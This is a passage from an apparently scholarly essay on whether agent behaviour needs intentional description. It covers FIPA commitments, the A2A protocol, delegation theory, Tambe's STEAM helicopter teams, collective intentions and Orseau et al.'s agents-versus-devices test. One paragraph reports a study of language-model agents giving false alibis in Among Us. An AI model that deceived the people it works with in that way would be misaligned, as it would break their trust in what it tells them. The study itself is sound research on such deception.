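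| The seller agrees | The seller intends to deliver and wants the buyer to believe so | The seller owes the buyer 50 boxes by noon on Friday |
| Noon passes without a delivery | Nothing definite follows | The seller has broken its commitment |
| The seller reports a failure | The seller meant to deliver, could have, tried, and no longer intends to | The commitment remains broken until the buyer releases the seller or accepts a remedy |

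In FIPA's definition, a seller that sends "agree" is reporting its own intention to deliver. An intention involves a goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it. A sincere seller should therefore deliver. If a seller hasn't delivered, it may still be trying, it may believe that it already has or that it can't, or it may have agreed insincerely, without ever intending to deliver.

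A reminder from the buyer would have a different result in each case. A seller whose driver left the plums at the wrong restaurant would send more once it learned of the mistake. One that had run out of plums would send none, and one that was still trying would deliver late. But the buyer can't tell from the messages exchanged by noon on Friday which of these sellers it is dealing with.

The commitment account treats them all the same way. At one minute past twelve the seller is in breach, whether its lorry broke down or it never meant to deliver. If the market enforces its rules, the account predicts what the parties will do next, for example that the buyer will keep its $200 and claim compensation, though it predicts nothing about the plums. It also explains why the seller can't escape the commitment by announcing that it no longer intends to deliver.

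So the mental account gives the buyer a better idea of what to expect, if the buyer can find out which possibility is real. But someone with access to the wholesaler's database could find the order marked "delivered" to the wrong address. That entry serves the same purpose as the belief, as the map entries did in the lost report. A buyer without access could still go by the wholesaler's delivery record, and a seller that was late with 3 of its last 40 orders will probably deliver this one too. The mental account is most useful to a buyer who has neither the database nor the delivery record, but it gives that buyer only a list of possibilities.

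FIPA itself needed the notion of commitment to explain its "request-when" message, in which one agent asks another to act as soon as some condition becomes true. In FIPA's explanation, the receiver should either refuse or take on a commitment, which lasts until the condition comes true, the sender cancels, or the receiver backs out with a refusal. But the formula for the message contains only the sender's intention and omits the commitment that the sender will rely on.

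Commitments also have problems. A message log can show that the seller agreed, but someone at the kitchen door has to decide whether 50 boxes arrived and whether rotten plums count. And if the seller's "agree" message is lost, the seller has a record of a commitment and the buyer doesn't, a mismatch like the one in the two generals problem.

Like a belief or goal, a commitment is about something, in this case plums on Friday, but it doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. A ledger entry with a deadline and a rule for marking it broken is enough.

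### The Agent2Agent protocol

Most recent work on communication between agents concerns programs built around large language models, which can read and write ordinary English. Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for such programs in April 2025. In June, the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit organisation, announced that it was taking on the project. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the number of supporting organisations grew from about 50 to more than 150 within a year.

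A2A's basic definitions do not mention what a sender believes or intends. One of the guiding principles in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is "opaque execution", which means that agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A guide to version 1.0 from the Agentic AI Foundation reduces the protocol to four standard objects:

- An *Agent Card* states who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it.
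- A *Message* consists of parts, which can be text, files or structured data.
- A *Task* is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history.
- An *Artifact* is what a task produces.

To order plums, the restaurant's program reads the wholesaler's Agent Card and sends a Message. The wholesaler's program replies with either a Message or a Task, whose state the restaurant can look up at any time. A Task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The restaurant can ask to cancel it, but the protocol doesn't guarantee cancellation.

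These objects and states are fixed, but what the restaurant wants may appear only as a sentence in a text part, such as "50 boxes of ripe plums by noon on Friday, please". If the wholesaler's program books a lorry, marks the Task completed and returns a confirmation as the Artifact, but the lorry never comes, the Task stays completed. A Task in a final state accepts no further messages, so the restaurant has to complain in a new Task.

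A Task resembles a commitment because both parties can follow it from beginning to end. But the agent that does the work also reports the Task's state, and none of the four final states specifies who owes what to whom. "Completed" means that the wholesaler's program has carried out the request as it interpreted it.

Several recent papers criticise this gap. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a flight-booking message that is well formed, although the protocol never checks whether both agents mean the same thing by "book_flight" or "New York". FIPA's messages had a field for naming a shared vocabulary, but the paper argues that FIPA also mistook agreement about form for agreement about meaning. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, has a similar gap. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), the protocol's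 designers left meaning largely unspecified to keep it simple and compatible with many systems. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) concludes that in both protocols the meaning is now in the models, where nobody can verify it.

That is very close to Singh's complaint, except that he worried about what the sender believed, and the new worry is how the receiver's model will interpret the text. A2A leaves private states out of the standard, as Singh advised, but doesn't replace them with commitments. The *Toolsuite* paper still recommends commitments because agents' internal representations are hidden, the same reason Singh gave in 1998.

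*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the old categories of speech act to free conversation between language-model agents in *Among Us*, a game in which some players have to deceive the rest. In its scheme, an utterance is an assertion if it presents its content as true, so a false alibi counts as one. Under FIPA's definition, a liar's "inform" would violate the first condition, and FIPA left insincere agents outside the scope of its standard. Describing a conversation that includes lies therefore requires a way to classify messages that doesn't depend on what the speaker believes.

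### What communication alone requires

The wholesaler could replace its program with one designed around explicit beliefs and intentions, a short database script, or a clerk at a keyboard. If the replacement sent the same replies to the same orders, the restaurant's program would not need to change. The two sides need to share conventions about which replies a message permits, what it puts on record and what it obliges anyone to do. A functional explanation can state these conventions. They work without beliefs and intentions, though beliefs and intentions may help someone design an agent that uses the conventions well.

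Free text can go beyond any such conventions. Suppose the order adds, "If the plums are poor, send something else that would make a good tart." No list of message types determines what will arrive on Friday. The restaurant's owner could go by earlier orders, but there may be none like this one. The obvious way to predict the delivery is to take the intentional stance and ask what a sensible reader who wanted to help would send, perhaps apricots. An account of the exchange in terms of Messages and Tasks assumes a reader that can work out what goes in a tart. This assumption is part of what Dennett calls a loan of intelligence, and to repay it the account must explain how the reader works this out.

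The sentence about the tart creates this need because it specifies a result and leaves the receiver to decide how to achieve it, not because it is in English. "Take box 17 to bay 4" is also in English, but it leaves the receiver as little choice as a 13-bit code would.

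## Simulated helicopter teams and the delegation of goals

The request for something that would make a good tart delegates a goal, unlike "Take box 17 to bay 4". Goal delegation is a stronger reason than communication or shared information to think intentional description is necessary, because the receiver has to work out how to achieve the goal.

### What a client has to believe about a contractor

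In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation very broadly. A "client" delegates a task to a "contractor" if the client needs or likes one of the contractor's actions and includes that action in its own plan. The task is a pair $(\alpha, g)$, where $\alpha$ is an action and $g$ is its result. A client that delegates a result always delegates some action too, though it may not know which.

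Suppose a fallen crate blocks the warehouse corridor and robot B has to get through. A cleaning robot patrols the building and removes whatever it finds in the way. B could rely on it in three ways:

| Kind of delegation | What B does | What B has to believe about the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Waits for it to come past | It can remove the crate and will do so in time |
| Mild | Pushes the crate onto its route | The same, and that moving the crate will make it act |
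| Strict, or strong | Asks it to clear the corridor, and it agrees | It can remove the crate, intends to do so for B, and has committed itself to B |

In weak delegation, as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, the client does not influence the contractor. In mild delegation, the client influences the contractor without an agreement. Strict delegation requires an agreement, and both parties must believe that it holds, believe that the other believes it, and so on.

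B can delegate weakly to the cleaning robot even if the robot doesn't know that B exists. The robot doesn't even need beliefs, since Falcone and Castelfranchi allow weak delegation to a "non cognitive" agent. If the contractor has a mind, the client must also believe that it intends to do the task. In strict delegation, the contractor's intention is part of the definition. But that doesn't show that an observer has to mention the intention, just as FIPA's definition of "inform" didn't show that programs have beliefs. Two robots could carry out the same agreement by storing a job number until the corridor is clear. Definitions of delegation also differ. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats it as a speech act directed at the contractor, so waiting for the cleaning robot wouldn't count.

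Any of these tasks can be closed or open. "Push the crate two metres to the left" is closed, because it specifies the action completely. "Bring it about that the corridor is clear" is open, because the contractor must also look for plans and choose between them. The client must then believe that the contractor can find a suitable plan as well as carry it out. Clients often have to set open tasks because they lack the up-to-date local knowledge needed to specify the action. B, for example, may not know what is blocking the corridor.

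A contractor can also depart from what the client asked for. If a restaurant orders plums for a tart, a wholesaler that sends plums gives "literal help". Adding the almonds for the recipe is "overhelp", and sending apricots because the plums are poor is "critical help". In "hyper-critical help", the contractor serves an interest that the client overlooked, for example by cancelling the delivery because the restaurant will be closed on Friday. Falcone and Castelfranchi think a contractor needs to recognise and reason about the client's goals to help in these ways. A wholesaler could also choose apricots from a table of substitute fruits, but somebody would have to write a table for every such case.

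Whether a task is open depends on whose view is taken, because Falcone and Castelfranchi define closed delegation by what the client or contractor believes about how fully the task has been specified. B's request is open for B, which doesn't know how the cleaning robot will clear the corridor. But the programmer who gave the robot three routines and a rule for choosing between them can predict its response from that rule.

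### Teams with a plan for each occasion

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Milind Tambe, 1997) describes simulated helicopter pilots for military training exercises. In an attack mission, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point. One or two scouts then inspect the position from which the company will attack, and the rest follow once the scouts report. Human pilots specify the missions. Each simulated pilot chooses its actions from a hierarchy of plans, each with rules for when to start, what to do and when to stop.

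The earliest version coordinated the pilots with hand-written plans for particular occasions. For example, one plan made a scout tell the others when it had finished scouting. This worked with two or three helicopters and few enemy vehicles. When the programmers added helicopters and the human pilots specified more complex missions, the teams began to fail in ways that nobody had expected:

- The commander broke off an engagement abnormally and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
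- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.
- One helicopter unexpectedly destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

The programmers at first responded by writing more plans. But they could write a plan for a failure only after seeing it, and new failures kept appearing as the teams grew.

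### Joint persistent goals

Tambe turned to a theory of joint intentions that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published in 1991. They contrasted ordinary traffic, in which road signs coordinate the drivers, with a convoy, whose drivers also share a goal. A driver can leave ordinary traffic without telling anyone, but a convoy driver who did so would let the others down.

Their central notion is the *joint persistent goal*. A team has such a goal to achieve $p$, relative to a reason $q$, if three conditions hold:

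1. The members mutually believe that $p$ is currently false.
2. They mutually know that they all want $p$ to become true eventually.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold $p$ as a *weak goal* until they mutually know that $p$ is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant. It becomes irrelevant if $q$ is false.

Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but what the members believe may be false. A member holds $p$ as a weak goal if it believes that $p$ is false and wants it to become true, or if it has privately discovered that $p$ is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and has committed itself to making this a mutual belief.

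A team member who discovers that the task is over can stop working on it but must still tell the others. The hand-written plans required this only in situations their writers had anticipated.

Tambe built the theory into a system called STEAM, which marks some plans as team plans. Before a team plan starts, the leader broadcasts a request, and nobody begins until every member has replied in turn. If the replies don't arrive in time, the leader repeats the request. Each pilot keeps a "team state", its own copy of what the team mutually believes, separate from its private information. To end a team plan, a pilot has to update the team state.

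### The commander who flew home alone

Suppose the commander receives an order from its superiors to break off the engagement. Under the hand-written plans, this satisfies the stopping rule of the commander's own "engage" plan, and its next plan is to return to base. Neither plan refers to the other pilots, and nothing has triggered their stopping rules, so the commander flies home while the rest of the company stays at the battle position.

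In STEAM, "engage" is a team plan. The order matches one of the plan's conditions for ending, but the commander's copy of the team state doesn't contain the order yet, so the commander considers sending a message. If it sends one, each pilot that receives the message updates its own copy and ends the plan too, and the company then starts the return flight together.

Whether the commander sends the message depends on costs. Let $B$ be the team's benefit from ending the plan, $C_c$ the cost of a message, $\tau$ the probability that the others don't already know, and $C_{mt}$ the cost of the confusion that would follow. Sending the message is worth $B-C_c$, and silence is worth $B-\tau C_{mt}$. The pilot therefore sends it only if

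$$\tau\, C_{mt} > C_c$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a message costs 1, an abandoned company costs 100, and there is a 20 percent chance that the others haven't heard the order. The expected cost of silence is 20, which is more than the cost of a message, so the commander reports the order. If a pilot passes a landmark in clear weather, the chance that a teammate missed it may be 2 percent and the cost of confusion only 10. The expected cost of silence is 0.2, so the pilot says nothing. (STEAM itself used only the values low, medium and high.) In poor visibility $\tau$ rises, so the pilots announce landmarks.

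STEAM also has rules for which roles a team plan requires. Some plans require every role, while others need only one member to succeed. A plan to wait for a scouting report requires both the scouts and those who wait, so losing the only scout makes it unachievable. A substitute can take over if it has the right abilities and isn't already indispensable elsewhere. It announces the change and drops its old duties. If nobody can take over, the company returns to base instead of waiting forever.

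### What the tests measured

Tambe reports that in benchmark runs STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures. The helicopter teams took part in about ten training exercises, and expert pilots judged their performance favourably. All 283 of STEAM's rules worked without change for a second kind of team, in which escorts protected transport helicopters. A simulated football team used only 110 of them, partly because its players had trouble recognising when a teammate had failed.

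Tambe also compared three ways of deciding when to communicate. A "cautious" team always sent a message, a "reckless" team sent one only if confusion would do serious harm, and a "balanced" team used the full calculation. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced one, and the simulation could not run cautious attack teams of more than six helicopters in real time. The reckless attack team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In one transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but it performed badly when the transports arrived late at the meeting point.

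All three teams had joint intentions, so this experiment compares communication policies and doesn't test joint intentions against another design. The evidence for joint intentions comes from the comparison with the older system, where Tambe lists failures but doesn't give failure rates. He estimates that reproducing STEAM's abilities with special-case plans could have required hundreds of them. That is plausible, since starting and ending the 17 team plans would alone take 51, but nobody built a system that way.

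### A rule for saying that the task is over

The results are good evidence that the theory of joint intentions helped the builders. An observer could still explain the commander's message with a rule that mentions no intentions:

> Send the team any fact in your memory that matches an end condition of the current team plan and is missing from your copy of the team state, if staying silent has a higher expected cost than sending it.

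This is close to STEAM's actual code. The code uses the phrases "communicative goal" and "mutually believed", but it tests whether certain entries are present. As with the Idaho vehicles, an observer who has the rule doesn't have to use the vocabulary that led designers to it.

The rule often predicts what happens even in failures that nobody listed, because it applies to every team plan and every end condition, whatever the cause. When expert pilots asked for the company to evade enemy vehicles on its route, the programmers added one end condition to the flight plan. All the helicopters would then break off the flight together, whichever of them saw the vehicles, although the programmers still had to write the manoeuvres. The hand-written plans lacked this generality, so an observer who knew only those plans would have missed a real pattern that the functional rule describes.

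The two accounts make different predictions if the commander's message gets lost. A commander with a joint persistent goal is committed to establishing a mutual belief that the engagement is over, so it should try again if it sees its teammates still firing. In Tambe's pseudocode, the commander updates its own copy of the team state as soon as it has sent the message and ends the plan without waiting for replies, so it would fly home alone, as it did before STEAM. Tambe, citing Halpern and Moses, acknowledges that mutual belief is notoriously difficult to attain over an unreliable channel and leaves the problem for future work. The intentional account can still explain the commander's behavior if we say that it falsely believes the others have heard, but we have to know the program to predict that it will form this belief after one unanswered broadcast.

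Or suppose the scout arrives safely but its camera fails without giving an error. It hovers at the battle position, detects nothing, and keeps looking. A human company that wanted to complete its mission would eventually ask what was wrong or send somebody else. STEAM's pilots can infer that a scout has failed if its helicopter is destroyed, if nobody has the role, or if the scout reports a problem. None of these applies here, so the company will wait indefinitely unless someone has made a time limit one of the end conditions.

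The rule therefore also predicts where the team stops being flexible. The theory of joint intentions describes what the pilots would do if they followed it fully, and the program implements only part of that behavior. A trainee who meets the company in an exercise and can't see the rules may still do best to treat it as a team with a shared goal. The trainee will then correctly expect all the helicopters to turn away if one of them spots a tank.

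The pilots themselves need little insight into one another. Before starting a new team plan, a pilot estimates how likely it is that its teammates are not yet committed to the plan. It can usually do this without tracking each of them. If the whole team has just finished a plan together and only one next plan is available, the pilot assumes that the others will choose it. This assumption, like message anticipation in the Idaho fleet, relies on the agents sharing a program.

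### Wanting the others to want it

Joint persistent goals specify when a member may stop. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge (2002), in *Collective Intentions*, ask what makes several agents a team in the first place. It isn't enough that they all intend the same outcome, since rivals may do so too. Write $I_G\varphi$ for "everyone in group $G$ intends $\varphi$". The group has a *mutual intention* if

$$M_G\varphi \equiv I_G\varphi \wedge I_G I_G\varphi \wedge I_G I_G I_G\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

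A group has a *mutual intention* when everyone intends the outcome, everyone intends that everyone intends it, and so on. It has a *collective intention* when its members also mutually believe that this mutual intention exists.

An example from the philosopher Michael Bratman shows why intending the same outcome isn't enough. Two people both intend to go to New York together, and both know this, but one plans to get there by kidnapping the other. The kidnapper presumably doesn't care whether the victim intends to go.

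Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge argue that two levels aren't enough either. In their example, three violinists compete for two solo parts. Each wants the concert to take place with themselves as a soloist, and wants each of the others to want it too, as long as the two of them would play together. But the first violinist does not want the second to want the third to want it, because those two might then play without the first. The violinists therefore form three competing pairs rather than a team. Similar examples show that no fixed number of levels is enough for every group, though in practice some finite number is enough for any particular finite group.

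These distinctions matter for prediction. If the train to New York is cancelled, two friends will look for a bus, whereas the victim will look for a way out of the station. As in Dennett's test with the mouse, a change of circumstances reveals what the behaviour was for. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge hope that giving necessary and sufficient conditions for a collective intention will make a team's behaviour easier to predict. But their logic leaves out time and action, so it can't be used by itself to predict that anyone will look for a bus. They handle the step from intention to action with a further notion, collective commitment, which depends on a plan and a division of the work.

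Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge give the example of a yacht in an emergency. The crew know their roles in advance, so the mutual intention is in place as soon as the emergency begins. An observer with the list of roles can predict who will go to the pumps without mentioning any of the nested intentions. If the person assigned to the pumps is missing, the list may not help. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge note that such cases require more communication.

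### Teams that follow scripts

The list of roles suggests a different picture of teamwork, in which agents seldom deliberate. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno (2026) propose starting from the assumption that agents reproduce established courses of action, or scripts. A script results from earlier deliberation and connects a recurring situation with an accepted response, so agents can follow it without weighing the reasons again.

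They draw on the economist Ronald Heiner, who argued that simple rules work better than optimisation when a problem is much too hard for the agent. Skilled chess players use standard openings even though the rules of chess don't require them. A supermarket offers one routine for completing a sale, though many others would be valid, and both the customer and the shop benefit because they know what will happen.

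STEAM gives this view some support. In early experiments with learning, Tambe's pilots turned the results of their general reasoning into rules for specific situations. For example, after the leader of a formation crashed, another pilot learned rules for taking over and telling the others. Tambe suggests that a well-practised pilot could rely mostly on such rules and use the general ones only in unanticipated situations. An observer of a practised team on a routine mission would then see pilots following scripts, even though the scripts came from reasoning about joint intentions.

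When no script fits, STEAM relies on more rules, which are general but still finite in number. For people, Boer and Sileno point to institutions such as courts, which exist partly to deal with what nobody could anticipate at design time. They still allow intentional description. In their account, standing desires select the script that suits the situation, and the intentional stance is more prone to error than the other stances but takes much less effort to use. Their claim is mainly about how agents produce behaviour, and it means we need not assume that agents deliberate afresh before every coordinated move.

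Agents may be able to cooperate without any of them having cooperation in mind. In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) argue that useful collective effects can emerge without planning among complex agents as well as very simple ones. They propose a single theory that covers both the social relations that agents represent and those they don't. So even if every member of a team has intentions, some of what the team achieves may need a functional explanation.

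### Delegation without a list of end conditions

STEAM's pilots can follow a rule for ending a task because someone has specified what counts as the end. When one language-model agent asks another to "find something that would make a good tart", no such list exists. Recent work tries to give a functional account of delegation to such agents by specifying limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as a set of permitted actions:

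$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}$$

An action $a$ is in the envelope if it passes four tests, which cover its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent may act freely inside the envelope and must ask at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it must either refer the matter upwards or do nothing.

This describes an agent's discretion without ascribing intentions to it. If the wholesaler's agent may spend up to $200 on fruit from approved growers, and the envelope works, we can predict that the agent won't buy $400 worth of cherries. But if apricots and peaches are both inside the envelope, we can't use it to predict which will arrive. A language model may also have to decide whether an action passes the tests. *Toward a Science of Intent* allows for this with a probabilistic version, in which actions with more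 serious consequences need a higher probability of passing. The account then still relies on Dennett's loan of intelligence, because it assumes a model that can judge whether apricots suit a tart.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for contractors to recognise when a request is technically safe but so ambiguous in context that they should challenge it or ask a human. This is even harder to put in a list. A STEAM pilot compares a fact with stored conditions, but this contractor would have to notice that the stored conditions may not capture what the client wants.

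Someone who can't write down the contractor's rules could still predict its behaviour from its record. But *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an artificial agent is not fixed at the moment of delegation. If the wholesaler has changed its model since the last order, past deliveries may not predict the next one well. The restaurant's owner could instead look up what cooks most often use in place of plums, which requires no view about what the agent wants. For a common substitution, this may predict the delivery just as well, but it would help less with an order unlike any that cooks have written about.

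## Experiments that set goal-based accounts against mechanical ones

The restaurant's owner could compare two accounts of what will be delivered, one based on what a helpful agent would send and the other on cooks' habits. If each account gives every possible delivery a probability in advance, the better account is the one that gave a higher probability to what came. Dennett's mouse was an informal test of this kind. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

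### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues imagine an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs, one step at a time. The observer can describe the system as a *device*, by giving a rule that leads directly from past inputs and outputs to the next output, or as an *agent*, by stating its goal and working out which outputs would achieve it. Any system can be described both ways, so they compare how well each description predicts the outputs. They leave out Dennett's design stance, so the comparison doesn't include functional explanations.

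A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent only takes saying that it wants to win. So a system that only reacts can still be easier to describe by its goal, and a simpler agent description doesn't show that anything inside the system plans.

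Neither "device" nor "agent" is a single hypothesis, because there are many possible rules and many possible goals. The observer therefore takes a weighted average over each family. Let $x$ be the inputs and $y$ the outputs so far. If $d(y\mid x)$ is the probability that rule $d$ gives to the outputs, and $\pi_u(y\mid x)$ is the probability that they would come from an agent with goal $u$, then

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

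The weights $w$ express how plausible the observer found each rule or goal beforehand. If the observer also starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

The odds in favour of the agent description are then $M_g/M_d$. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how much weight the observer gives each one.

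### A triangle among balloons

The experiment tests the calculation on a small grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. The experimenter moves a triangle up, down, left or right, and the program has to classify the triangle as either heading for a balloon or only reacting to what is in front of it.

A device rule here depends on the kind of cell ahead (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and the triangle's last move, which gives 24 situations and more than $10^{14}$ possible rules. The agent account has only four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the program works out the best moves from every cell and assumes that the triangle usually makes one of them, with an unknown rate of mistakes.

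Both sides learn from the triangle's past moves, but the agent side can apply what it learns more widely. Suppose the triangle has been in one of the 24 situations $n$ times and has always turned left. By the paper's formulas, the device side gives another left turn a probability of $(n+1)/(n+4)$, which is 0.25 on the first occasion and 0.79 after ten. In a new situation, the probability is 0.25 again. The agent side uses how often the triangle has made the best move towards a particular balloon, wherever the triangle was. If it has done so $n$ times in a row, with only one best move each time, the next best move has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten moves this is 0.92, even in a part of the grid the triangle has never visited.

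The table shows five of the results. Its values are the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole path under each account. Lower values are better, and a decrease of 1 means the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

| What the triangle did | Device cost | Agent cost | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 100 million to 1 for device |
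| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The clumsy route in the third row is still classed as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple reactions would have led there. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and it was classed as a device. The list of four goals didn't include avoiding walls, which might also have described what this triangle wanted.

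The change of balloons in the fourth row shows how much the result depends on the details of the goal model. When the model assumed a single goal throughout, it scored 92.1 (lower is better), and the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. The odds favored the agent description only after the researchers allowed for changes of goal, which they made less likely the longer a run had lasted. This was reasonable because earlier work had found that people often switch goals midway. But adjustments like this could make almost any goal account fit, so researchers should make them before the test.

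The random path shows that the better of the two accounts can still be poor. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would have produced a loss of $100\ln 4$, or 138.6, which is lower than that of either account. The 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device therefore means only that the device account fit the path slightly less badly than the goal-based one.

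The contest was also uneven. The agent side had a map of the whole grid, while the device side saw one cell and remembered one move. A rule that used the triangle's coordinates might have predicted the straight run much better. Orseau and colleagues discuss the opposite extreme, in which the device family includes every computer program and a program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Some of those programs plan routes to balloons. For every agent there is then a device that behaves identically, and describing it costs at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the path. Against a rival this broad, intentional description can be more economical, but it can't be indispensable in principle. (They also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, which greatly weakens this result.)

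### A cart and a fallen crate

A hypothetical example shows which observations matter most. A cart carries parcels along a corridor to a packing station. Under the fixed-route model, the cart repeats a stored list of moves, and each routine move has a probability of 0.9. Under the goal model, the cart wants to reach the station, and each routine move has a probability of only 0.8 because other moves would also get it there.

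Suppose the observer starts with even odds and sees ten routine moves. The odds for the goal model are then

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^{10}\approx 0.31$$

So the fixed-route model leads by about three to one. Now a crate falls and blocks the corridor. The cart turns round, takes a side aisle and rejoins its route beyond the crate. The fixed-route model gives each of these three moves a probability of 0.1, but the goal model still gives 0.8, so the odds become

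$$0.31\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^{3}\approx 158$$

The three moves around the crate outweigh the ten routine moves, and it would take 53 routine moves to cancel them out. An observer who kept adding up every move on days without obstacles would therefore gradually return to the fixed-route model, even though the cart would still drive around the next crate. Looking at the disturbed stretches on their own is a better way to learn how the cart responds to obstacles.

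However, a fixed route is a weak alternative to the goal model. The crate is evidence against it, but not against a model that adds the rule "if the corridor is blocked, take the side aisle". If this model gives each of the 13 moves a probability of 0.9, and the goal model gives each 0.8, the odds for the goal model against it are $(0.8/0.9)^{13}$, or about 0.22.

The goal model could still end up more probable if the observer gave longer models less starting weight, as Orseau and colleagues do in the version with all computer programs. If the engineer's model takes ten bits more to write down than the goal, its starting weight is 1,024 times smaller, and the odds are about 221 to 1 in favour of the goal. This advantage comes entirely from the goal model's brevity, since the engineer's model predicted every move better. To show that the goal model also predicts better, the observer would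 have to block the cart in a way the rule doesn't cover, for example by closing the side aisle as well, and the engineer would have to state the rules before seeing what happens.

### When each cart must predict the other

In the next version, a second cart travels towards the first from the far end of the corridor. A short north aisle and a longer south aisle lead round the crate, each wide enough for only one cart. The carts can see each other at first, but each has to commit to an aisle before it sees which one the other has taken. If they choose the same aisle, they meet in the middle and one has to back out.

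With one cart, the goal model predicts the north aisle. With two, cart 1 should go south if it expects cart 2 to go north. But if cart 2 works the same way, both will go south and meet there. If each expects the other to think of this, both will go north. The carts' destinations and the layout of the building no longer determine which aisle is best. The goal model has to divide its 0.8 between the aisles, with 0.4 for each. The other two detour moves follow from the choice of aisle and keep their 0.8, so after the same ten routine moves the odds against the fixed route are

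$$0.31\times\frac{0.4}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^{2}\approx 79$$

This is half of what they were with one cart, and each further encounter of this kind counts against the goal model by another factor of two.

The observer can sharpen the prediction by also assuming that cart 1 expects cart 2 to take the short north aisle. The model then assigns a probability of 0.8 to cart 1 taking the south aisle. But a simple reaction, "if there is a cart at the far end, go south", makes the same prediction, and adding more crates to the corridor won't distinguish the two explanations. The observer has to change what cart 2 can do without changing what triggers the reaction. One way is to load cart 2 with a shelf that is too wide for the north aisle, in full view of cart 1's camera. If cart 1 predicts cart 2's route from the aisles cart 2 can use, it will take the north aisle. If it only reacts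 to the presence of another cart, it will go south and meet cart 2 there. Even a cart that passes this test might only be running a copy of cart 2's program, as in the message anticipation proposed for the Idaho fleet.

The carts' need to predict one another gives an observer a reason to attribute expectations to them, but messages or conventions can remove that reason. If each cart announces its aisle by radio before entering, an observer with the message log can predict their choices with the rule "the second cart takes the aisle that the first did not announce". A convention that cart 1 always goes north also makes the choices predictable, without any messages. One could also treat the pair as a single agent that chooses both aisles at once, which raises the separate question of how to measure whether a group is organised enough to be treated this way.

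### More goals than the evidence can separate

In the cart example, each side began with one or two models. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what happens if the observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), contains the proofs.

A *teleo-environment* combines a goal and a set of beliefs in one object. It consists of an environment that the system might believe it is in, which can be quite unlike the real one, and an event that counts as success. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other behaviour would be more likely than the system's own to bring about success at least once in that environment.

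Every system has at least one reading of this kind. A trivial one attributes to the system an environment in which nothing it does affects its chance of success, so all behaviour is equally good. Less trivially, if a system's behaviour is deterministic, there is always a teleo-environment in which that behaviour is better than any other. In this environment, the system permanently loses any chance of success if it departs even once from what it actually does.

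For the cart, this means that driving round the crate fits the goal of reaching the station. But driving straight into the crate would also have fitted a goal, since the observer could say that the cart believed its only hope was to keep to its usual route. So if all goals and beliefs are allowed, the crate experiment can't show that the cart isn't an agent. Further experiments wouldn't help, because McGregor and colleagues already assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs.

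They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite Orseau and colleagues' test as the kind of approach it challenges. In the second paper, McGregor and colleagues write that their work casts doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues got clear results on the grid because they fixed the map and allowed only four goals.

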